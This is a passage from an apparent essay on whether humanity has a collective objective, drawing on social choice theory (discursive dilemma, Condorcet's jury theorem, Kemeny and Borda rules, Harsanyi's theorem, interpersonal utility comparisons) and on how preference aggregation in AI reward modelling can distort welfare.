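Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what this would require in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act on both when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot that finds toppled cylinders and sets them upright. A group can meet the same conditions, but only if its beliefs and goals are consistent enough to act on, which is difficult even when every member is perfectly consistent.

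Suppose the 55 people are deciding whether to adopt policy E. They all agree that they should adopt it if and only if it would work and they can afford it.

| Number of people | Would E work? | Can we afford it? | Should we adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | Yes | No | No |
| 17 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 38 to 17** | **Yes, 37 to 18** | **No, 35 to 20** |

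Nobody in the table has made a mistake. Yet majorities hold that E would work, that it is affordable and that the group should not adopt it. Together, these judgments contradict the principle that everyone in the table accepts. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

The group could vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows, but it would then adopt E against the wishes of 35 members. If it voted only on the conclusion, it would reject E, but for no reason that a majority accepts. Even a perfect world model, which would include every entry in the table, would not determine which majority to overrule. Changing the voting method does not remove the difficulty either. List and Pettit proved in 2002, in a result related to Arrow's theorem, that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it treats all members alike and settles each question by the same rule,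 using only members' answers to that question.

A group that acts over time therefore has to construct its view. If the 55 people decide on Monday that E would work and on Tuesday that they can afford it, then on Wednesday they have to let those votes settle whether to adopt it, or go back and change one, rather than simply take a fresh vote.

Someone who believes there is a hidden fact about humanity's objective could accept all of this. Once a court has settled on its procedures and built up a body of rulings, an outsider can discover what the court holds by reading the rulings. The same would be true of humanity if it were organised like a court. But humanity's objective would then exist because people had chosen the procedures, and different procedures could have produced a different objective from the same people.

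To qualify as an agent, then, humanity would need some way of forming shared judgments and goals, a way of dealing with conflicts between them, and enough compliance to carry out the goals. It would not necessarily need a world government. List and Pettit even allow that a group could in principle be an agent without its members intending to form one.

The best case in favour is probably the protection of the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member state of the United Nations has ratified, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Scientific panels report on the state of the ozone layer, governments tighten the rules in response, and production of the worst chemicals has almost stopped. This behaviour looks a lot like the robot's with its cylinders.

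The same example also provides the best case against reading a collective objective off humanity's behaviour. Manufacturers replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. From 1997 the Kyoto Protocol listed them among the gases that rich countries had agreed to limit, while the ozone treaty's phase-outs continued to increase demand for them. No body had the job of deciding which aim came first. Governments agreed to phase hydrofluorocarbons down in 2016. Although one could say that humanity noticed its inconsistency and corrected it, as an agent should, reconciling two environmental treaties took almost two decades, and the governments that negotiated the change differed greatly in how accountable they were to their populations.

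Humanity seems to act somewhat like an agent on a few narrow questions, where an observer could infer its aim from what it does. But a collective objective has to rank outcomes that differ in many ways at once. The ozone treaty doesn't show how much economic growth humanity would give up for a cooler climate, and humanity has no procedure for deciding this.

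## Treating disagreement as error around one correct answer

If humanity's collective objective is a hidden fact, then a right trade-off between economic growth and a cooler climate already exists, even though humanity has no procedure for choosing one. People who disagree about it are like the visitors who guessed the weight of Galton's ox, in that most of them are somewhat wrong. A world model could then infer the right answer from eight billion flawed opinions. Rousseau and Condorcet both defended versions of this idea, and Condorcet worked out the mathematics of a simple case.

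### The general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguishes the will of all, which is the sum of what people want for themselves, from the general will, which concerns only their common interest. In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he claims that the general will is what remains of the private wills after taking away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another".

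The passage is obscure, but it can be read as describing an average. Suppose it would be best for a town if each household paid 100 coins towards a sea wall. A family on the shore wants everyone to pay 130, a family on the hill wants 80, and a family saving for a wedding wants 90. Their private interests shift their answers by +30, −20 and −10, which cancel out, so the average is exactly 100. If the wedding family also lived on the shore and wanted 130, the shifts would not cancel and the average would be about 113. Rousseau saw this problem and wanted citizens to be well informed but not to confer before voting. He warned that the members of a faction in effect cast a single vote between them.

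In the later chapter *Voting*, Rousseau argues that a citizen who votes on a law is giving an opinion about whether it fits the general will, so anyone in the minority was "mistaken" about what the general will was. He adds that this holds only while the majority still seeks the common interest. He describes Rome during the quarrels between patricians and plebeians as "two States in one", each with its own will.

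A follower of Rousseau could therefore object that the table of 55 people contains the wrong data. It records which policy each person prefers, when it should record which policy each person thinks is best for all 55. That seems a fair objection, and a world model could predict the answers to either question. But suppose 30 of the people take "best for all" to mean the highest total wellbeing, and 25 take it to mean the best outcome for the worst-off. The two groups are then answering different questions, and counting their answers together doesn't produce a correct answer to either question.

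### Condorcet's jury

In 1785 Condorcet showed how reliable a majority can be when one of two options is correct. His theorem assumes that each person has the same chance of picking the correct option, that this chance is above 50%, and that people's errors are independent. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. When each person's chance is below 50%, larger groups do worse. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

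The size of the majority matters too. If people are right 60% of the time and neither option looked better beforehand, each vote in an option's lead multiplies the odds in its favour by 60/40, or 1.5. D's lead over C in the table, 43 to 12, gives odds of almost 290,000 to 1 that D is better. E's lead over D, 28 to 27, gives odds of 3 to 2, the same as we would get by asking one person. Rousseau's advice fits this. He wanted near-unanimity for the gravest questions and accepted a majority of one only when a decision couldn't wait.

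People's errors are rarely independent, because people rely on shared sources such as newspapers. Suppose that on 80% of questions the shared evidence is sound and each person is right 70% of the time, while on the other 20% it is misleading and each person is right 20% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 80% of the time, and adding more people doesn't help.

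In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this difficulty is general. Errors may be independent given the evidence people share, but when that evidence is misleading, people are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups is an artefact of unjustified assumptions. They defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable, which fits the example, where reliability rises from 60% to 80%.

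They also describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. This assumption is easy to forget because the arithmetic works whether or not it holds. If 60 out of 100 people prefer coffee to tea, we can put those numbers into Condorcet's formula and get a very high probability that coffee is correct, even if neither drink is.

### Voting as estimation

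Condorcet's jury model has only two options, so choosing among five policies takes a richer model. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) sets out the general method. It starts from the assumption that there is a correct winner or ranking, and adds a noise model, which is an assumption about how individual answers scatter around it. The maximum likelihood estimate is then the answer that would have made the observed votes most probable. Because this procedure gives an answer for every set of votes, it is itself an aggregation rule. It would also offer a way around Arrow's theorem, since one would choose a rule for its accuracy rather than for meeting a list of requirements that no rule can meet.

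Condorcet proposed a noise model for rankings. Each person takes the options two at a time and puts each pair in the correct order with probability *p*, which is above one half. If her answers go round in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), she starts again. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, give the resulting formula. Five options make ten pairs, so the probability that a person submits a given ranking is proportional to

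p¹⁰⁻ᵈ × (1 − p)ᵈ,

where d is the number of pairs on which her ranking disagrees with the correct one.

Multiplying these probabilities across all 55 people adds up their disagreements, so the ranking most likely to be correct is the one with the fewest total disagreements, whatever the value of *p*. This is the Kemeny rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that Condorcet had already found the right method for estimating the ranking.

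The 55 people make 550 pairwise judgments. The ranking E D C B A contradicts 194 of these, fewer than any other ranking does. It is the most likely correct ranking, although nobody submitted it. The runner-up, D E C B A, contradicts 195.

Young showed that E can top the most likely ranking without being the policy most likely to be best, because Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option than the head-to-head count does. A policy's probability of being best is the total probability of the 24 rankings that put it first, so D's total can exceed E's. Procaccia and colleagues explain that if votes are noisy enough, the most likely best option is always the Borda winner, which in the table is D, with 136 points to E's 134.

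Which policy is more likely to be best depends on how noisy the votes are. If people order each pair correctly with probability *p* = 60%, E is about 1.5 times as likely as D to be the best policy. This advantage shrinks as *p* falls, and below roughly 52.4% D is more likely than E to be best. Two people could therefore agree on the table, the existence of a correct answer and the form of the noise model, but still recommend different policies because they disagree about how accurately people judge.

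Data can help to settle this dispute, at least. The value of *p* that best fits the table is about 59%, which favours E. So someone who believes in the hidden fact can use a respectable method to reach a definite answer.

Somebody who doesn't believe in the hidden fact can reach the same ranking. In *Optimal Group Decisions*, Young compares the eighteenth-century search for the true ranking with the modern view that people differ in their values and that the aim should be a fair compromise. He finds that both lead to Condorcet's method under suitable conditions. An arbitrator who only wanted to contradict people as seldom as possible would also choose E D C B A, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether we have discovered a fact or made a compromise.

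### Choosing the noise model chooses the rule

Conitzer and Sandholm reversed the usual approach of starting from a noise model. They took familiar voting rules and asked whether each one is the maximum likelihood estimate under some noise model. They considered only models in which, given the correct answer, people's votes are independent and follow the same probabilities.

| Rule | How it works | Can it estimate the best option? | Can it estimate the full ranking? |
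|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, such as Borda and plurality | Add up points for each place in a person's ranking (plurality counts only first places) | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly drop the option with the fewest first places | No | Yes |
| Bucklin | Count top places, then top two, and so on, until an option passes half the voters | No | No |
| Copeland | Count head-to-head wins minus losses | No | No |
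| Maximin | Judge each option by its worst head-to-head result | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Accept head-to-head results from the most lopsided down, skipping any that contradict earlier ones | No | No |

If two separate batches of votes each make A the most likely answer, the combined votes must do so too, so their test rules out any method that picks A from each batch but not from the combined votes. The single transferable vote fails this test when it is used to find the best option. Suppose that of 13 people, 6 rank B A C, 4 rank A B C and 3 rank C A B. C drops out and A beats B by 7 to 6. Another 13 people vote the same way with B and C swapped, so A wins there as well. When all 26 votes are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A drops out first.

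Conitzer and Sandholm's proof gives explicit noise models for the scoring rules. The Borda rule picks the option most likely to be correct if each step up a person's ranking doubles the chance of finding the correct option there. In the table, D has two more Borda points than E, so this model makes D four times as likely to be correct. Plurality picks the option most likely to be correct if the correct option is twice as likely to be in first place as in any other given place. Since 18 people put A first and 12 put B first, this model makes A the most likely to be correct, 64 times as likely as its nearest rival, B. The other 37 people put A last, but under this model last place counts the same as second place.

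So E, D and A can each be the correct answer, depending on what we assume about error. Anyone who picks a noise model is also picking an aggregation rule. They may not notice, because a noise model looks like a technical assumption about data.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if votes need not be independent, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, so the method excludes none of them. For any rule, we can choose a noise model that assumes the rule is always right, by giving probability zero to every set of votes on which it would return a wrong answer. Even a dictatorship qualifies if we assume that the dictator never makes a mistake.

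A good reply is that noise models can be tested, sometimes by checking people's judgments against the truth. Procaccia and colleagues became interested in the subject through EteRNA, an online game whose players design RNA molecules and vote on which designs a laboratory should make. The laboratory then finds out which ones fold properly, and over many rounds the results could show how players tend to err. Judgments about humanity's objective can't be checked this way, but we can still compare how well different noise models fit the votes.

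Condorcet's model, which assumes a hidden fact, fits the table poorly. Even with *p* at its best-fitting value, the model gives any one person about a 1 in 160 chance of submitting A D E C B, yet 18 of the 55 people submitted it. A crude model with two camps, one that always answers A D E C B and one that puts A last and orders the rest at random, makes the table more than 10⁴¹ times as probable as Condorcet's model does. We devised the two-camp model after seeing the votes, which gives it an advantage, but the difference in fit is more than large enough to outweigh that.

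The 18 could still be a faction in Rousseau's sense, with the other 37 closer to the truth. Liu and Moitra (2021) show in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* that a suitable method can approximately recover the correct ranking even when up to a tenth of the voters collude, provided that everyone else's errors follow Condorcet's model. But the supposed faction here is a third of the population, which is more than that result covers. And if we explain the table by two groups, each with its own ranking, the votes don't determine which ranking is humanity's.

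Procaccia and colleagues note that unless noise is very high, any reasonable method finds the true ranking with relatively little data. Eight billion people making independent errors of the kind Condorcet described would supply far more than enough, so the Kemeny and Borda rules should produce almost identical rankings. If the two rankings differed more than slightly, that would be evidence that people's disagreement isn't error of this kind.

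### A test to tell error from conflict

Suppose that 60% of a large population chooses E over D. A fallible jury would produce that split if E were correct and each member were right 60% of the time. Two groups with opposed interests would also produce it if 60% of people belonged to the group that favors E. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers usually fit reward models as if the people answering were a fallible jury.

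With one anonymous answer per person, no statistical method can distinguish the two cases, however many people answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this and add a further possibility, that many people have no preference but the questionnaire forces them to choose. Asking the same person the same question twice helps a great deal:

| Population | Share choosing E | Two different people disagree | One person contradicts herself |
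|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible jury: everyone chooses E 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Opposed groups: 60% always choose E, 40% always choose D | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent: 20% always choose E, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 48% | 40% |

A person in the jury disagrees with herself as often as with a stranger, while a person in the opposed groups never disagrees with herself. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement as the variance, across people, of each person's average answer, with E scored as +1 and D as −1. They prove that it equals twice the difference between the last two columns, which gives 0 for the jury, 0.96 for the opposed groups and 0.16 for the mostly indifferent population.

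Repeated questions can't distinguish a person who has no preference from one who has a preference but answers almost at random, so Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people abstain. In their simulations, a method that used only single anonymous answers did little better than chance at telling the three cases apart. A method that used both repeated answers and abstentions identified them reliably.

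The result assumes that, given a person's stable outlook, her second answer is independent of her first, which is easy to violate. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, a passing error will look like a settled view. If an argument has changed her mind in between, a real conflict may look like noise. Waiting a few weeks between answers probably reduces the memory problem but gives people more time to change their minds.

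The repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues used gives a rough idea of what the test would show. Most of the variation in how people's answers differed from the average remained weeks later. This is hard to reconcile with the view that disagreement, at least among Americans answering surveys, is mostly momentary error.

But persistent disagreement can have causes other than conflicting values. Saravanan and colleagues stress that it may come from a stable difference in how people understand the question. It may also come from a stable mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that policy E would close her hospital will choose D every time. To distinguish her from someone who simply wants what D offers, we would have to ask what she thinks each policy would do, and which she would choose if their effects were what the evidence suggests. A good world model could predict both answers, but the second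 concerns a situation she has never been in, and current models are worst at predicting those.

### What two different questions reveal

Asking each person two *different* questions can reveal much more than whether people disagree persistently. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes every option by a list of features and every person by the weight she gives each feature. How much she likes an option is the weighted sum of its features.

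Suppose half the population wants the opposite of what the other half wants on either taxes or immigration, but we don't know which issue divides them. We ask everyone to choose between two packages: low taxes with open borders, or high taxes with closed borders. Then we ask them to choose between low taxes with closed borders and high taxes with open borders. Whichever issue divides them, each question splits the population 50/50, so we can't identify the issue from single answers. But if they are divided over taxes, each person picks the same tax level both times, and if they are divided over immigration, each person picks the same border policy both times. We can only detect this pattern if we know which two answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect such comparisons without recording who gave them.

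In general, one comparison per person is enough to find the average of everyone's weights, and so the option with the highest average satisfaction, but it can't show how widely the weights are spread. Two comparisons per person determine the entire distribution of weights in the population. Geometrically, one comparison divides the space of possible weights into two halves and shows how many people are in each. Two comparisons show how many people are in the overlap of two halves, and knowing this for every pair of comparisons determines how people are distributed across the whole space.

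The theorem's conditions are demanding. People's preferences must be weighted sums of features that the researcher can already measure, and the available questions must be varied enough to test every possible trade-off. The theorem also assumes that we know the true frequencies of answers, so in practice the method needs many respondents. Ge and colleagues scale each person's weights to the same overall length, because comparisons alone don't show whether one person cares more than another. The "average person" they recover depends on that scaling.

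If the conditions hold, we learn a lot about the population from very little data. We still don't get a collective objective, because somebody has to choose which measure of social welfare to optimise. Halpern and colleagues point out that knowing the distribution makes it possible to optimise any such measure, whether it is average satisfaction or one that gives more protection to people who would do badly.

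### Where the jury reading holds

Treating votes as evidence makes sense for factual questions, such as "Would E work?" in the earlier example of 55 people deciding whether to adopt policy E. If 38 say yes and 17 say no, and they have considered the question with some care and independence, the majority is probably right, and later events can show whether it was.

Treating disagreement as error also makes sense when people share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it. If all 55 people wanted only to minimize deaths from flooding, their rankings of A to E would be opinions about which policy saves the most lives, and a noise model would be appropriate for combining them. Condorcet's theorem would then be a reason to consult many people instead of a few, as long as they were more often right than wrong.

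The shared goal also has to include how much weight each aim gets, though. People who all want fewer deaths and lower taxes can agree on every fact about a sea wall and still vote differently because they weight the two aims differently. The near-universal wish to avoid human extinction has the same limits. Which of two policies makes extinction less likely is a difficult factual question, and a world model might well give a more accurate answer than any vote. But how much economic growth to give up for a one-point reduction in the risk has a correct answer only if people also agree on what growth is worth.

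## Putting different people's preferences on one scale

Adding up everyone's utilities to get a collective objective requires a common unit, and people's choices don't supply one. When people disagree about what growth is worth, a world model that included each person's utility function would not be enough, without such a unit, to determine whether those who want to give up some growth would gain more than the others would lose.

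### Why choices leave the unit open

Researchers can work out a person's utility function by offering her gambles. Suppose Ana thinks E is the best of the five policies and C the worst. We give E 10 points and C none, then offer her a choice between D for certain and a gamble that brings E with probability *p* and C otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 20%, D gets 2 points. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) shows that numbers assigned this way predict all her other choices between gambles if she satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, such as transitivity.

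The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary, though, so doubling all of Ana's numbers or adding the same amount to each wouldn't change her choices.

This matters as soon as we add Ben's numbers to hers:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Total | Total with Ana's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| E | 3 | 0 | 3 | **6** |

Doubling Ana's numbers changes which option has the higher total, although neither she nor Ben would choose differently. Adding 100 to all of Ana's numbers wouldn't change the result, because it raises both totals equally. Adding up people's preferences therefore requires a common unit, but not a common zero point. A rule that protects the worst-off person has to compare how well off people are, not just how much they gain or lose. The economist John Harsanyi distinguishes these two kinds of comparison in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008).

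### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that appears to show that a collective objective must be a sum. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises for a fixed population facing gambles with known probabilities:

1. Each person's ranking of the gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
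2. The collective ranking satisfies them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good collectively. If it is also better for someone, it is collectively better.

It follows that the collective ranking orders gambles by the expected value of

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is a person's utility function and each w is a positive weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example in which two people, Ana and Ben, both like bananas best and coconuts least. The outcome in which both get bananas scores 1, and the outcome in which both get coconuts scores 0. Ana finds an apple as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Ben finds a strawberry as good as a 50% chance of a banana and a 50% chance of a coconut. How good is it, collectively, if Ana gets an apple and Ben gets a strawberry?

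- Consider two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ana her apple and Ben his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, the coin decides which of them gets their fruit, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of their fruit either way, so by premise 3 the two gambles are equally good.
- By premise 2, a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. Two coconuts are worth 0, so giving both people their fruit is worth as much as giving Ana alone her apple plus giving Ben alone his strawberry.
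- Let *w* be the value of the outcome in which Ana gets a banana and Ben a coconut. Her apple is as good for her as a 60% chance of that banana, and Ben gets a coconut regardless, so her apple alone is worth 0.6*w*.
- Let *v* be the value of a banana for Ben and a coconut for Ana. By the same reasoning, his strawberry alone is worth 0.5*v*, and the answer is 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*.

Applying the argument to two bananas gives *w* + *v* = 1, but the theorem doesn't determine how good it is that Ana gets the banana and Ben the coconut. With eight billion people there are eight billion weights, though only their ratios matter. If Ana wants E and Ben wants D, some weights favour E and others favour D, so even for two people the theorem alone doesn't determine which is better.

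The theorem does require consistency, so anyone who settles one trade-off between Ana's interests and Ben's has settled all of them. Harsanyi also argued that a person who follows the premises must act *as if* she had compared different people's gains, even if she thinks such comparisons have no factual basis. So we could work out the weights if we already had a collective objective, but we need the weights to construct one.

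Current alignment research uses the theorem this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it to justify restricting an AI system's objective to weighted sums, and the paper's formula takes the weights as an input.

The premises are open to dispute. In the first coin toss, Ana and Ben always do equally well or equally badly, while in the second, one of them always gets a coconut. Someone who values equality for its own sake could prefer the first gamble even though it is no better for either person. Greaves accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject premise 3.

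### Utility and wellbeing

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up numbers derived from people's preferences between gambles, and that nobody had shown these numbers measure wellbeing.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Two people have the same total wellbeing whether they get 5 units each or one gets 10 and the other gets nothing. But their utilities add up to about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so the equal outcome ranks higher by the theorem's sum. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the same square root makes each person cautious with her own wellbeing. She would take 5 units for certain over a coin toss between 10 and nothing. Under Harsanyi's premises, the right attitude to inequality depends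 on the right attitude to risk, but the theorem doesn't establish what either is.

Greaves probably gives the best reply. She argues that the word "wellbeing" was never precise enough to have a correct unit that gambles might fail to capture, as the objection assumes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk repeat her comparison with boxes. We may know that one box is bigger than another, but "twice the size" could refer to height, surface area or volume. If she is right, measuring wellbeing by gambles makes a vague term precise, and Harsanyi did not confuse two quantities. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that a related reply identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still finds it inadequate.

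Greaves's reply seems persuasive for a single person, but it doesn't help much with a collective objective. She sets aside the other half of the objection and accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* sum. If wellbeing had no definite unit until somebody chose a way to measure it, that choice is part of any objective built on wellbeing.

### Candidate scales

One way to get a common unit is to give everyone's numbers the same range, with each person's best option at 10 and her worst at 0. Another is to give them the same variance, a measure of how widely a person's scores spread around her own average. These two methods can disagree:

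| Policy | Ana | Ben | Total, equal range | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.2 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 10 | **12** | 12.9 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 10 | **14.5** |

Ben likes or dislikes every policy as much as he can, while Ana puts A and B in the middle. Her scores therefore have a smaller standard deviation, 3.4 against his 4.9. Multiplying her scores by 1.45 gives both sets equal variance and moves E ahead of D.

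Both methods are easy to defend, and the data don't favour either. Equal range gives everyone the same distance between their best and worst options. Equal variance gives everyone the same typical difference between two policies, so people with moderate opinions don't lose influence.

The results of both methods also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a policy F, which Ana likes as little as C, and which Ben likes so little that E falls halfway between D and F for him. On the equal-range scale, F is now Ben's zero, so his scores for A, B and E rise from 0 to 5. E then beats D by 15 to 12, even though F scores 0 in total and neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about the other five policies.

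A more serious problem is that neither method accounts for how much each person has at stake. If Ana's options range from keeping her home to losing it, and Ben's differ only in the colour of the town hall, equal range gives them equal influence.

Harsanyi tries to account for such differences with *extended preferences*, which rank combinations of a position in life and the personality of whoever occupies it, such as being Ana under policy E or being Ben under policy D. He supposes that psychological laws determine how much utility a person with given traits gets from given circumstances. A single function V, with traits as one of its inputs, would then cover everyone.

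An observer who imagines being Ana adopts Ana's preferences, and when she imagines being Ben she adopts his, but she can't tell from either set of preferences how the two lives compare. In *Extending the Original Position*, Hammond (2013) proposes letting the observer choose her probability of becoming each person, which would reveal how she compares their lives. But two observers might choose differently, and then somebody would have to decide whose comparisons to use.

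Other scales measure wellbeing more directly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several, each of which relies on an assumption of its own:

- Health economists use versions of the *time trade-off*. If two years in some state are as good as one year in a good state, the first state scores ½. This assumes that wellbeing simply adds up over a life, so that an extra year is worth as much to someone who has already had ninety.
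- The *person trade-off* asks how many people in one state would matter as much as one person in another. It can't tell us whether to add up wellbeing across people, because it already does so.
- One could count the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends a unit of this kind. If Ana could notice twice as many steps as Ben between her worst and best policies, her numbers would count double, and E would beat D by 20 to 14.
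- One could identify pleasure with something physical, such as how fast certain neurons fire. This rules out the possibility that the same activity feels better in some circumstances than in others.

### Whether the comparisons are factual

The economist Lionel Robbins is the best-known sceptic about comparing different people's satisfaction. Robbins (1932) wrote that even aggregates like national income rest on assumptions that are "essentially conventional in character", though he didn't object to calculating them. In a comment published in 1938, he retold the story of a Brahmin who rejected counting everyone's happiness equally because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but didn't think he could prove him wrong scientifically. He was willing to assume that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction,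 but *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* notes that he regarded this as an ethical assumption.

Harsanyi thought Robbins and others had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. If you can't use your ticket to a Mozart concert, you might give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, and you may well have good evidence about who that is. You could be wrong, particularly about someone from a very different background, but Harsanyi argued that the possibility of error doesn't make the judgement meaningless. He made an exception for cases such as an esoteric art form, where an outsider may be unable to tell whether its admirers really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

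Harsanyi seems right about cases where the difference is large. It is hard to believe there is no fact about whether a broken leg hurts Ana more than a paper cut hurts Ben. With a world model that accurately represented both their nervous systems, we could presumably establish more facts of this kind, and might even have been able to refute the Brahmin's claim about his capacity for happiness.

These facts would still not determine the weights. Somebody would have to decide that pain and pleasure are the right things to measure, even though Ana may prefer a difficult life spent on something she cares about. The Brahmin could accept the measurements and still insist that his happiness matters more. So comparisons between people can be partly factual without giving us a collective objective.

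### What pairwise choices conceal

The data that developers use to train AI systems have a further problem, which remains even if we assume a common unit. Developers usually assume that a person who gets *d* more units of utility from E than from D chooses E with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

This is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, model. It gives a probability of 50% when *d* is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 4. The curve flattens out, so someone who cares four times as much is not four times as far from 50%. As a result, very different populations can produce the same data:

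| Population | E's share of choices | Average gain from E |
|---|---|---|
| One third gain 4 units, two thirds lose 1.05 | 50% | +0.63 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| One third lose 4 units, two thirds gain 1.05 | 50% | −0.63 |

In the first row, the minority chooses E 98% of the time and the majority 26% of the time, for an overall average of 50%. If each person gives one anonymous answer, we couldn't tell even from an unlimited number of answers whether adopting E would raise total welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the majority's loss were 1.1 units, people would choose E only 49.4% of the time, yet adopting it would still raise average welfare by 0.6 units.

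Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises under any model in which the probability of choosing an option is not a linear function of the utility difference. If it were linear, each preference would shift the win rate in proportion to its strength, so one could infer the average gain from win rates.

### How much welfare this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the consequences can be. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means people could end up with a third of the average utility they might have had.

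The model puts everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and multiplies each difference by a number β before applying the logistic formula. The higher β is, the more consistently people choose what they prefer. At β = 5, someone whose utility is 1 for E and 0 for D chooses E over D 99.3% of the time.

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

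(β/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 for larger β. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special option and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0 from the special option and a tiny amount from each of the others. If β is 5 and the tiny amount is 0.01, a minority of about 2.5% makes every option win exactly half its comparisons. The special option has an average utility of 0.025 and each of the others about 0.010, but the data don't show which option is special, so no method can do better than guessing.

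More answers per person might reveal the minority, as they did with the tax and immigration packages. But the same bound applies to any method that rarely chooses an option that loses all its head-to-head contests, which includes most voting rules people consider sensible. With a slight change to the example, the special option narrowly loses every contest, even though it is by far the best on average.

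Once developers have fitted a reward model, they usually adjust the chatbot to score well on it. Nash learning skips the reward model and looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat in comparisons on average. Developers normally also limit how far training can move the chatbot from its original behaviour, which makes a large difference to the results:

| Method | Distortion without that limit | Distortion with it |
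|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Reward model | At least about β for large β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

Without the limit, fitting a reward model amounts to choosing the Borda winner, and the distortion is at most about 6.4 at β = 5. The limit may put the best-scoring output out of reach, leaving a choice between two others. If people seldom compared those two directly, the reward model may rank them wrongly, because it mostly fits the comparisons that people made often. For some ways of selecting pairs to compare, Gölz and colleagues find no upper bound on the distortion, even when β is fixed.

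These worst cases show that a method can handle its data without error and still choose an option with much less total utility than another. They don't show how much welfare current chatbots lose.

A perfect world model could avoid this loss. Gölz and colleagues note that enough answers from one person to the same questions would reveal her utilities, except for where zero lies, and a perfect model could predict those answers. If Ana chose E over D 98% of the time, we would infer a difference of about 4 units from the logistic formula. But this inference treats consistency as a measure of how much people care, and assumes that β is the same for everyone. If Ana is just more careful than Ben, with twice his β, the method doubles her utilities relative to his. Response times, which Halpern and colleagues mention as another clue to how strongly people feel, have the same problem, because some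 people answer everything quickly.

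## Choosing an aggregation rule

People who can't agree on a common unit for utilities can still combine rankings, as most voting rules do. But five well-known rules each pick a different policy for the 55 people, whose rankings from best to worst are ADECB (18 people), BEDCA (12), CBEDA (10), DCEBA (9), EBDCA (4) and ECDBA (2).

Under plurality, A wins with 18 first places. A two-round runoff keeps the two options with the most first places, A and B, and everyone then chooses between them. The other 37 people all put A last, so B wins 37 to 18.

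The single transferable vote keeps dropping the option with the fewest first places until one option has a majority:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | – |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | – | – |
| 4 | 18 | – | **37** | – | – |

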